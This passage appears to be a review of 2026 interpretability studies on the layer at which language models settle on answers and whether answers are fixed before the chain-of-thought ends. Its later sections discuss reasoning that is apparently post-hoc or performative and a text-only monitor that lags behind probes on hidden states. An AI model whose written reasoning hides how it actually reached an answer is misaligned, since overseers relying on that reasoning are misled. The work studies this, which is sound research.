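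The layer at which edits at the last position start to work depends on the vector. Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token's state towards another country's capital, using a vector as long as the state itself. At least 90% of pushes succeeded from layer 7 onward when they used the direction that the output layer uses to score the word, but only from layer 28 when they used the J-lens direction for the same word. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8.

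A vector already in the output layer's coordinates can pass through the remaining layers almost unchanged. Its success at layer 7 shows only that later layers preserve it, not that the model had begun to form an answer there. The layer at which edits to the question stop working is therefore a better marker of where the answer becomes fixed than the layer at which edits to the last position start working.

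### Adding months

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, compared both kinds of edit on the calendar sums described earlier. They used 144 prompts, one for every combination of 12 starting months and 12 intervals, and took the month with the highest logit as the answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 95% right, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

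The task is well suited to separating a question from its answer. "Two months from March" and "four months from January" both lead to May, and if a model makes no mistakes, the 12 prompts that lead to each month include every starting month once and every interval once. The difference between the average states for May and August, for example, therefore can't reflect a difference in how often any month or interval appears in the prompts, which was the flaw in the example with painters and towns. However, Haim and McNamee grouped prompts by the model's answer, so errors disturb this balance, especially in Qwen.

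They steered the input side by changing the state at the starting month. For "Two months from March", they could add the average state at "June" minus the average state at "March", which should move the answer from May to August. They steered the output side by changing only the last token's state, adding the average state for August answers minus the average state for May answers. They made both edits at every layer and for every target month.

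In all three models, input-side steering had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output-side steering had the larger effect in the last third. The starting points and the answers are both months, so the two edits might have interfered. Haim and McNamee therefore also steered the interval, for example from "two" to "five", and this too worked only in the earlier layers.

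The handoff in Gemma came at layer 22 of 34, or 65% of the way through, very close to this switch. The two studies used different models, tasks and edits, so their agreement is good evidence that what the reply depends on really changes.

### Angle and length

The steering vectors changed both the direction and the length of a state. To find out which was related to the model's predictions, Haim and McNamee used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, either 15 tokens or 500 to 600 tokens long, all ending with a full stop. At each layer, they measured the angle and the straight-line distance between the states for every pair of passages, then checked whether either measure matched the difference between the model's next-token predictions.

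At the final full stop, where the token is always the same, both measures followed the predictions more closely with depth. At the fourth token from the end, where the words vary, only the angle did. It had no relationship with the predictions in the early layers but a clear one in the last third of the network. Distance never had a stable relationship with them. The two measures are linked by

distance² = length₁² + length₂² − 2 × length₁ × length₂ × cos(angle)

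so the lengths must account for the difference. They vary between tokens and contexts in ways that have little to do with what the model will predict. In passages with shuffled words, even the angle didn't consistently follow the predictions.

The researchers also measured how many directions the states vary in, using the *participation ratio*:

participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …)

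Each v is the variance in one direction. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and one dominant variance gives a ratio near 1. At the final full stop, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then stayed fairly steady. This reorganisation ended well before the switch from input to output, and Haim and McNamee don't know how the two are related.

They then returned to the calendar sums and changed only the direction or only the length of a state. The angle-only edit gave the state the average direction for another month but kept its original length. It still changed the answer when applied at the last token in the late phase. The length-only edit, which gave the state the average length for another month, did not change the answer at any layer or position.

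The angle-only result also makes it less likely that early moves in Rana's experiments failed only because they were too small. The angle-only edit replaced the whole direction of the last token's state, and it still didn't redirect the answer in the early layers.

Haim and McNamee conclude that the angle of a late state represents the prediction, while its length carries information about the context that doesn't decide the prediction. They test this separation by examining what happens when each property changes.

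Their explanation starts from the output layer. Leaving out a constant, each token's logit is

logit = length of the state × (token's row in the output layer · direction of the state)

Suppose the direction gives Argentina a score of 2 and Chile a score of 1. At length 1, Argentina gets 73% of their combined probability. At length 2, the logits are 4 and 2, and Argentina gets 88%. The length changes the size of the lead but not which answer the direction favors, so direction and length already seem to separate answer identity from commitment.

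Llama, Mistral and Qwen rescale the final hidden state to a standard size before the output layer, so its original length has almost no effect on the reply. Each layer also rescales its input. Changing a state's length at an earlier layer can still change its weight relative to what later layers add, but the network's design makes a large effect unlikely. The failure of length-only edits is therefore weak evidence about what the models learned to store in the length. Haim and McNamee suggest that rescaling may favour representing predictions by angle.

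The other half of the claim, that lengths carry context, is inferred from how the lengths vary. The study did not test whether length alone predicts any property of the context. A state's length is also a single number, while its direction depends on thousands, so nearly everything the state contains, including the topic, must be in the direction. Separating direction from length therefore doesn't separate answer from topic.

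It is puzzling that angle-only edits to the question's tokens failed at every layer, including the first few, where ordinary steering worked. In those early layers, the state at "March" is still close to the vector for the word, so giving it the average direction for "June" should have much the same effect as writing "June" in the prompt. The study also covers only one type of sum in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result extends to questions about facts or opinions.

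### Rank and probability in the logit lens

Two studies applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the answer becomes fixed at very different depths. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied it to the last token of multiple-choice prompts and ranked the four answer letters at each layer. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual choice rises most in average rank, and found it at layer 18 of 32. On a test of common sense, the top-ranked letter was correct for 24% of questions before this layer, about chance, and for 63% after it.

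The method found the same layer on three of the four datasets. The layer also stayed the same with three or five options, with numerals instead of letters, and after fine-tuning. The corresponding layer was 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-2B. Because the method detects letters, it identifies the layer where the letter appears at the last token, and the model may have picked the option earlier.

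*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the correct answer's token, instead of its rank, at the end of each step in a model's written reasoning. In 12 of 14 configurations of the same Llama model, more than 80% of the rise in probability came in the final 13% of the layers (about the last four).

Much of this difference could come from the choice of measure. At layer 18, all four letters might have tiny probabilities, with C already ahead of the others. Probabilities also exaggerate late changes. If an answer's log-odds against all other tokens rise by 1 per layer over 14 layers, from −12 to 2, the answer still gains 86% of its final probability in the last four layers. A late jump in probability therefore doesn't show that the answer became fixed late.

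Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer's direction in the output layer affects the reply. They erased this direction from the hidden state at the final token, multiplying the subtracted part by a strength of 1 to 10, and counted how often the final answer switched between right and wrong. The results below are for a planning test (ProsQA) and a set of competition maths problems (MATH-500). The R1 models are versions of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

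| Model and test | Depth 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93–0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, planning | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| R1 32B, maths | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| R1 32B, planning | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

Even within one model, the peak moves with the task, from halfway through the layers on maths to 86% of the way through on planning. But the 32B results come from 20 problems each, so 55% is only 11 answers. At strength 1 the edit removes the direction, but at strength 10 it reverses the direction and makes it nine times as large. Li and colleagues tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. Some replies collapsed into repeated fragments of a word, and an equally large edit in an arbitrary direction might do similar damage. The table shows that models are sensitive to this edit at several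 depths, but it doesn't show where the answer becomes fixed.

### The same layer at different tokens

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), a study of medical coding, comes closer to isolating one decision in one forward pass. In the study, Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from 5,651 codes listed in the prompt. The first letter of each code stands for a broad clinical area, and the model writes that letter as a separate token. Saha Roy took the hidden states at the point where the model writes the letter and replaced them, layer by layer, with those from another patient's summary. The clinical area appeared at that position only from layer 24 of 40 onward. Of the 40 attention heads most important for choosing the letter, 24 were in layers 24 to 31 and none were in layers 0 to 11.

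Saha Roy also cut the text off before the letter and made the model name a code immediately. In 36% of cases, the model could already give the right clinical area, typically from seven tokens before the letter. Disabling 16 heads, chosen from a set mostly in layers 12 to 23, severely weakened this ability but had much less effect on the letter when the original text continued. The model could therefore give an answer on demand before its written answer was fixed. However, the swaps bring in everything about another patient, and the answer is itself a subject area, so they can't separate topic from answer.

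Token position matters even more in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-4B chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Four tokens separate the user's message from the reply: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". The researchers plotted the states at layer 31 along the directions in which they vary most. States leading to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the first token but were cleanly separated at the last.

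These four tokens are the same in every prompt, so their wording can't explain the separation. As with the multiple-choice probes, the result depends on the readout position. Even when such a plot shows overlap, a probe might still find a preference in a less prominent direction.

Within this model, reading and steering also worked best at different layers. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. Steering was most effective at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the relative odds of the long-term choice by up to 3.4, and it weakened from layer 23. Attention at layer 24 was important according to several methods. This attention may carry the preference to the last tokens, after which the preference would be easier to read but harder to change.

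It is less certain that the preference concerns time. When only the sooner reward could arrive before a deadline, the model still chose the later one about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Probes at the same tokens also predicted an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with over 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31. High probe accuracy in this region therefore isn't specific to the choice.

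### States recorded after the answer

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, recorded states after the model had read an answer. Marín took 300 questions, such as which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, and appended either the right answer (911) or a wrong one (999). The logit lens then gave a *commitment ratio* at each layer:

commitment ratio = probability of the right answer / (probability of the right answer + probability of the wrong answer)

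After the model read the right answer, the ratio rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 about 80% of the way through the network. After it read the wrong answer, the ratio fell to 0.08, 85% of the way through LLaMA-2 13B and 91% of the way through Mistral 7B. Marín interprets the fall as active suppression of the right answer. But in both cases, the state favours the answer the model has just read, a pattern Marín also compares to confirmation bias. The model didn't choose either answer, so the ratio can't show when it would have chosen one.

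Probes distinguished right from wrong answers best at depths of 0.21 to 0.47, much earlier than the lowest commitment ratios. Marín also reports that the two answers shifted the state by nearly equal amounts but in different directions, which resembles Haim and McNamee's result. However, the recordings may be flawed. In LLaMA-2, the states for right and wrong answers had a cosine similarity of 0.99 at layer 0, where a state is only the vector for its token. Different tokens normally have quite different vectors, so the last token may often have been the same in both versions.

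### Knowledge and reasoning questions

Most of these experiments use questions that a model can answer immediately. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two tests of knowledge (BioMixQA and SciQ) with two of reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). They trained probes to predict the correct option from the hidden states of Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B at the last token of the prompt.

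On the knowledge tests, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of all three models. In Llama and OLMo, accuracy on the reasoning tests stayed close to the score for always guessing the most common letter. In Qwen it began to rise around layer 20 of 28 and peaked at 18 percentage points above that baseline on logic and 11 on maths, compared with gains of 22 and 69 points on the knowledge tests. Because the two kinds of test used different prompts, Wang and colleagues ran every test with both prompts, and the knowledge answers were still easier to read.

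The probes tested for the correct option, so this result doesn't show that answers to reasoning questions become fixed later. A model that needs to write out its working may not have computed the correct option by the end of the prompt. It could still favour a wrong option, perhaps at the same depth where its answer to a knowledge question becomes fixed. Probes trained to predict the model's own choice could detect this.

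### Which differences are real

The table converts the main estimates to depth. Studies number their layers slightly differently, so small gaps mean little.

| Study | Model | Task | Position | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and McNamee | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Calendar sums | Question tokens and last token | Steering; layer where the larger effect switches sides | About 0.67 |
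| Zahedi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Capitals | Country's token | Patching; layer where it stops working | 0.65 |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Capitals | Last token | Push along output direction or J-lens direction | From 0.21 or 0.82 |
| Saha Roy | Qwen3-14B | Diagnosis codes | Where the model writes the code's first letter | State swap | From 0.60 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Sooner or later reward | Prompt states for probes; during generation for steering | Best probe; best steering | 0.72; 0.53–0.61 |
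| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B, Granite 2B | Multiple choice | Last prompt token | Logit lens, rank of letters | 0.56, 0.63, 0.69, 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning tests | Ends of reasoning steps | Logit lens, probability | Mostly after 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues | R1 32B | Maths; planning | Final token | Removing the answer's direction | Peak at 0.50; 0.86 |
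| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Logic and maths | Last prompt token | Probe for the correct option | From about 0.71 |
| Marín | LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B | Facts | After an appended answer | Best probe; lowest commitment ratio | 0.35, 0.47; 0.85, 0.91 |

The first two rows give the strongest evidence for a real transition. In them, four models stop depending on the question's tokens at a depth of 0.65 to 0.67. Saha Roy's swap at a different kind of position gives a similar depth of 0.60, and the onset depths in Rana's study, 47% to 71%, include this range. All of these models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the depth could be different in much larger ones.

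Some of the variation between models also looks real. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the same method and datasets for all four of their models and still got values from 0.56 to 0.80, with little change between datasets. They suggest that larger models settle earlier, but the four models come from different families and differ in much more than size.

The gap between 0.56 and the last 13% of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B probably reflects the choice between rank and probability more than when the model decides. The gap between 0.21 and 0.82 in Gemma comes entirely from the method, because the model, the position and the target words were the same. Marín's depths describe a different process, since the model had already read the answer. Differences between tasks are harder to judge, because Li and colleagues' peaks rest on few problems and very strong edits, and Wang and colleagues'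 probes track correctness.

An answer can still change after it stops depending on the question's tokens. Haim and McNamee could still change it at the last token, where output-side steering had its largest effect after the switch. The answer may also keep gaining strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the letters' ranking became more accurate after layer 18, rising from 63% to 80% on the common-sense questions, so the leading letter was still changing for some questions. None of these studies measured answer concentration at each layer, which would show whether the favoured answer becomes fixed before the strength of the preference does.

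## Whether the answer is settled before the written reasoning ends

A model makes a new pass through its layers for every token, so the layer at which an answer becomes fixed in one pass doesn't show when it becomes fixed over the whole reply. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning makes 500 passes before it answers. The leading answer could stay the same throughout those passes, change partway through, or emerge only near the end. If the answer is settled early, the written reasoning may mislead readers about why the model gave it.

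### Timing a yes-or-no verdict

Zhang and colleagues measured this with tasks in which the verdict comes last. In the original version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether four numbers had an even sum. It had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". For 12, 31, 20 and 14, the lines would be 43, 34, 77, "odd" and "no".

At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model found each answer as a continuation. An answer can have several wordings, and each wording has a score:

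score of a wording = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

An answer's score is the logarithm of the total probability of its wordings, and

margin = score of yes − score of no

This is the signed log-odds margin again, calculated from the model's probabilities without a probe. However, it depends on which wordings the researchers include, and it compares continuations that may both be very unlikely. For example, the model isn't about to write a verdict when it is halfway through the second line.

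The model always picked its most probable token, so restarting it partway through a reply would only reproduce the same ending. This rules out the simpler test of letting the model finish from each point and seeing what it answers.

*Answer onset* is the first token at which a text-matching program can read the verdict. *Commitment time* is the commitment point defined earlier, from which the eventual answer keeps the lead after reaching a margin of at least 2. The *lead* is the number of tokens between them:

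lead = answer onset − commitment time

| Version | Replies | Correct | Mean onset | Mean lead | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original parity task | 96 | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Reworded prompt | 96 | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 |
| "Affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 64 | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 if correct, 14 if wrong |

The preference became stable before the verdict in all but two of the 352 replies. Raising the required margin from 2 to 8 shortened the mean leads but left them between 13.7 and 20.8 tokens.

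The parity leads are less impressive than they look because the model reveals the answer when it writes "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, but the text-matching program waits for the verdict on the fifth. In the original version, roughly ten tokens separate the last digit of the total from the verdict. In a typical reply, the preference therefore became stable at about the point where the model had written the total and only had to say whether it was even. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more tightly controlled templates, the mean lead on the parity versions fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, so the model may already have written "even" or "odd" by the time its preference became stable.

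The comparison task gives better evidence of an early answer. When the model was right, its preference was usually stable almost from the first token, before it had written either sum. A model can often estimate which pair of numbers has the larger sum without adding them up, but an estimate doesn't help with parity. Even in the stricter replication, the mean lead on the comparison task was 13.7 tokens.

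A strong preference at the start could also be meaningless. The researchers tested a rule that stops as soon as the margin reaches 2 and the same answer has led for three tokens in a row. On the parity versions, the rule stopped almost immediately, and the leading answer matched the eventual verdict only 51% or 52% of the time. On the comparison task, it matched 95% of the time. The model could therefore strongly favour an answer to a parity problem before doing any of the arithmetic, and then switch, often several times. In the stricter replication, rules tuned on other replies matched the verdict at least 89% of the time, but none stopped until the model was some way through the template.

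A stable preference can also be wrong. The model got ten comparisons wrong, and in eight of them its preference had settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict.

### Answer preference and progress through the template

A linear probe on the hidden state at layer 21 of 36 also predicted the margin, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 when the training and test replies came from the same version of the parity task. The correlation was lower when the test version was missing from the training data: 0.77 on the original version, 0.73 on the version with the other answer words and 0.44 on the version with the reworded prompt. A probe trained on all three versions together worked well on each, so the information was always present, but the direction that carried it changed with the prompt.

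These probes might only be detecting how far through the template the model is, since the margin tends to grow as the verdict approaches. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to compress each state into two sets of eight numbers, one for predicting the margin and one for predicting progress. New probes predicted the margin with a correlation of 0.79 to 0.94 from the first set and 0.40 to 0.72 from the second. The second set predicted progress better. Training with shuffled labels removed these differences.

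The separation is far from complete, because the progress numbers still contain a good deal of information about the margin. The researchers also trained the network to produce this split. The result shows that an observer can partly distinguish answer preference from progress, but Qwen's own layers may not separate them.

Pushing the last token's state at layer 24 along a probe direction had little effect. The strongest push moved the margin the intended way in 68% of cases, but by an average of only 0.12, when the typical margin was about 2.6. In a small test, none of the written verdicts changed. The push may have been too weak, or it may have made no difference because the model could still read the total it had already written.

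### The coming word as a rival explanation

Most other studies of written reasoning rely on probes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) raises a serious objection to this method. A model that weighs several candidate answers names them in its reasoning. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that finds the final answer there might only be detecting the next word.

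They tested this with DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. They used only replies that ended in the correct answer, and took the hidden state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the reply hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these states to predict which candidate was about to be mentioned, and another to predict the final answer. They also used logical deduction questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark.

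| Model and task | Coming mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The chance level is higher for the coming mention because that mention is never the right candidate. Too few deduction replies met the original conditions, so the last row includes positions after the reply had named the answer.

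The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's name appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

The probe was sensitive enough to detect an answer that Han and colleagues planted by adding the right candidate's vector to each state. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7% at a tenth of the full dose, and to 24.9% at a thirtieth. The test covers only answers encoded along that vector, so the model could have stored its answer in another form.

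An exploratory patching experiment also changed the next word far more often than the final answer. Replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's changed which name came next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% for a state from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5%. The effect on the next word is unsurprising. The model could still reread the puzzle after the swap, so the stable final answer doesn't show that it had already chosen that answer.

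These results are a good reason to distrust a high probe score near an answer's name. They are weaker evidence that models generally decide late, because the puzzles require written steps. When Llama had to answer immediately, it was right 17.8% of the time, which is chance level. The models may not have worked out the answer when they first mentioned a wrong candidate, in which case there was no final answer for the probe to detect. The two probes were also trained separately, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary answer probe responds to the upcoming mention instead of the final answer.

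Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. The model reasoned at length about MMLU questions, and the probes could use the states at all earlier tokens. The researchers tested the probes at positions where the next option the model mentioned wasn't its final answer. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat a guess of the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the coming-mention probe beat the same guess by 23.0. The final-answer probe already had a 40.2-point advantage before the reasoning had referred to any option by its letter, so the coming mention can't fully explain that probe's accuracy.

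On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, this probe also predicted the model's answer (79.8% of the time) far more often than the correct one (11.5%). The gap between the two probes is harder to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a reply while the next mention changes.

The reversal could come from the model, the task, the positions or the type of probe, since all four differed. An attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed because the coming-mention probes didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. But Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the first pattern on the puzzles, showed the second on MMLU in an exploratory test at layer 19, so the choice of model can't be the only cause.

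### Answers available from the start

The Qwen3-8B result agrees with a study of much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each piece of reasoning off at various points and predicted the final answer in three ways. A probe read the hidden states at every token up to the cut and learned which ones to weight most. *Forced answering* made the model choose a letter immediately. A monitor, another language model, read only the text and judged which answer, if any, the reasoning was heading towards.

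On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step from the first onward. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the monitor's. A value near 0 means that the answer became clear in the text as fast as it became readable in the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Some of the delay on MMLU arises because the researchers instructed the monitor to give no answer unless the text clearly favoured one.

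Once the probe was confident, the rest of the reasoning often made little difference to the result. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. But early confidence could be wrong. On one question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that fits Python 2, then switched answers when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

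On MMLU, a linear probe on single tokens was right only 32% of the time, while the probe that could read all the tokens was right 88% of the time, so the answer was not present in the same form at every token. A linear probe can do much better at one fixed token. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning. For questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone, the direction from "no" states to "yes" states predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every model.

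The order of the options was random, so the probe can't have been detecting an option's letter, but it might have been detecting the subject matter. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on questions about whether an action is socially acceptable, and descriptions of unpleasant actions probably use different words from descriptions of pleasant ones. Cox and colleagues didn't compare their probe with a classifier given only the question.

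In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also predicted answers from the prompt alone. They told models to explain before choosing from five options, and small neural networks predicted the choice better than chance. Similar networks predicted the length of a reply, the number of steps in a solution and which animal would appear in a story. The researchers call this *response planning*, but they leave open whether the models use the information. A prediction from the prompt needn't reflect a plan, because a question about where grapes go before checkout already makes "grocery cart" a likely answer.

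They also found that predictions were good at the start of a reply, worse in the middle and good again near the end. They tested this for the animal in a story and for whether a medical answer would be correct. They suggest that the model begins with a global plan, then concentrates on the next few words. But they trained their probes on prompts and then applied them to later tokens. If the relevant direction shifts as the reply progresses, as it did when Zhang and colleagues reworded their prompt, the probes' accuracy could drop without any loss of information.

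### Answers formed along the way

Arithmetic gives a very different result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a problem such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and writes out the steps. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer, token and variable. Before the reasoning began, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the final answer 17% to 36% of the time, depending on the type of problem. During the reasoning, this rose to 95% to 100%. Eight other models gave similar results on the problem type that all the models were tested on.

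Intermediate results were easier to decode before the reasoning began. In the example, B depends only on numbers in the question, and the best probe decoded it correctly at that point 50.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% of the time in Qwen2.5-32B.

The researchers then patched in states from a different problem to see which ones the answer depended on. Replacing states in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states in the question hardly ever did. The states that mattered most were close to the answer or at the step that last gave the required value.

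Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer. The patching experiment supports the narrower claim that the model relied on what it had written. It kept the original reasoning in place after a change to the question, so the model could still read "B = 5" in its own text. The experiment doesn't show what determined that reasoning, which the researchers exclude from the study.

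*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* also reports that models plan only a short way ahead. Probes for precise answers became accurate only near the end of the reasoning, even on simpler tasks. Probes could sometimes detect the gist of an answer early, especially when the task depended more on meaning than on explicit steps. Answers predicted from this early signal were less accurate than the model's own immediate answers, and much less accurate than those it gave after reasoning, so the signal seems closer to a rough guess than to a completed calculation.

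An answer can also form during the reasoning and still be settled well before the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the commitment boundary, the step from which a model's answer no longer changes. In nearly all the reasoning it examines, the model starts without a confident guess. The model then often moves straight to the final answer, but sometimes passes through other guesses first. After the boundary, the model's guess is almost always the final answer, and the remaining steps seem to have no effect on it.

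### Difficulty or the kind of task

These results may differ because models have the answers to easy questions before they start reasoning and have to work out the rest. Boppana and colleagues tested this by giving the same MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the reasoning. The questions were the same, so the difference may come from how hard they were for each model. But the probes trained less reliably on some of the smaller models, which could also have lowered their accuracy.

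The results from Cox and colleagues allow a closer look, because they include the models' accuracy with and without reasoning. Averaged over the five models, the figures are:

| Questions about | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially acceptable actions | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
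| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The difficulty explanation fits the table only in part. Answers were less readable in advance on the tasks where models did worse without reasoning. However, the answer was much easier to read in advance for sports than for logic, though the two were about equally hard and reasoning raised accuracy by between 9 and 10 points on both. The individual models fit the explanation even less well. On logic, reasoning didn't help Gemma 2 2B at all, yet its AUROC was only 0.688. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 points, and that model had the highest AUROC of the five, at 0.878.

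The kind of task explains this better. Someone who knows who Lionel Messi is can judge immediately whether he might shoot a free throw, but a model has to combine several statements to put three books in order. Kudo and colleagues explain the difference between their results and those of Cox and colleagues in much the same way.

The arithmetic problems are also evidence against difficulty as the main cause, since the models solved almost all of them. The simplest type, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ?", needs a single addition, which a model with 7 billion parameters can probably do without writing anything down. Before the reasoning began, the best probe found the answer only 35.8% of the time. The examples in the prompt included written steps, so the model may not have computed the answer until its own written steps required it. On another type of problem, which included a variable that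 wasn't needed for the answer, the probes could read that variable's value at most 44% of the time at any point.

The parity and comparison tasks differ in a similar way. Both use four numbers and the same five-line format. Qwen3-4B was more accurate on parity, but its preference for an answer settled much earlier on comparison, where a rough impression of the numbers is often enough.

An answer therefore seems to appear early when the model can recall or estimate it directly, and late when it depends on intermediate results that the model works out in its written reasoning. Questions that depend on such results are often harder, which is why the findings on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ so much. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons between tasks that also differ in wording and format. A stronger test would apply the same probe to questions that one model answers equally well without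 reasoning and that differ only in the number of steps they require.

### Early answers that can still change

An answer that is readable before the reasoning can still be easy to change. Cox and colleagues took correct replies and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the answers rarely depended on the written reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. This changed 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms but only 10% to 38% on questions about acceptable actions, although the answers had been almost perfectly readable in advance on both tasks.

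Steering also had mixed results. Adding the "yes" or "no" direction at every token of the reply switched more answers than adding random directions of the same length. In one example, the model justified its new answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote the answer itself, so some of the effect may come from that last step rather than from changing an earlier choice.

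They repeated the test on GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason before answering. Its answers about anachronisms could still be predicted in advance, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the same direction hardly changed them.
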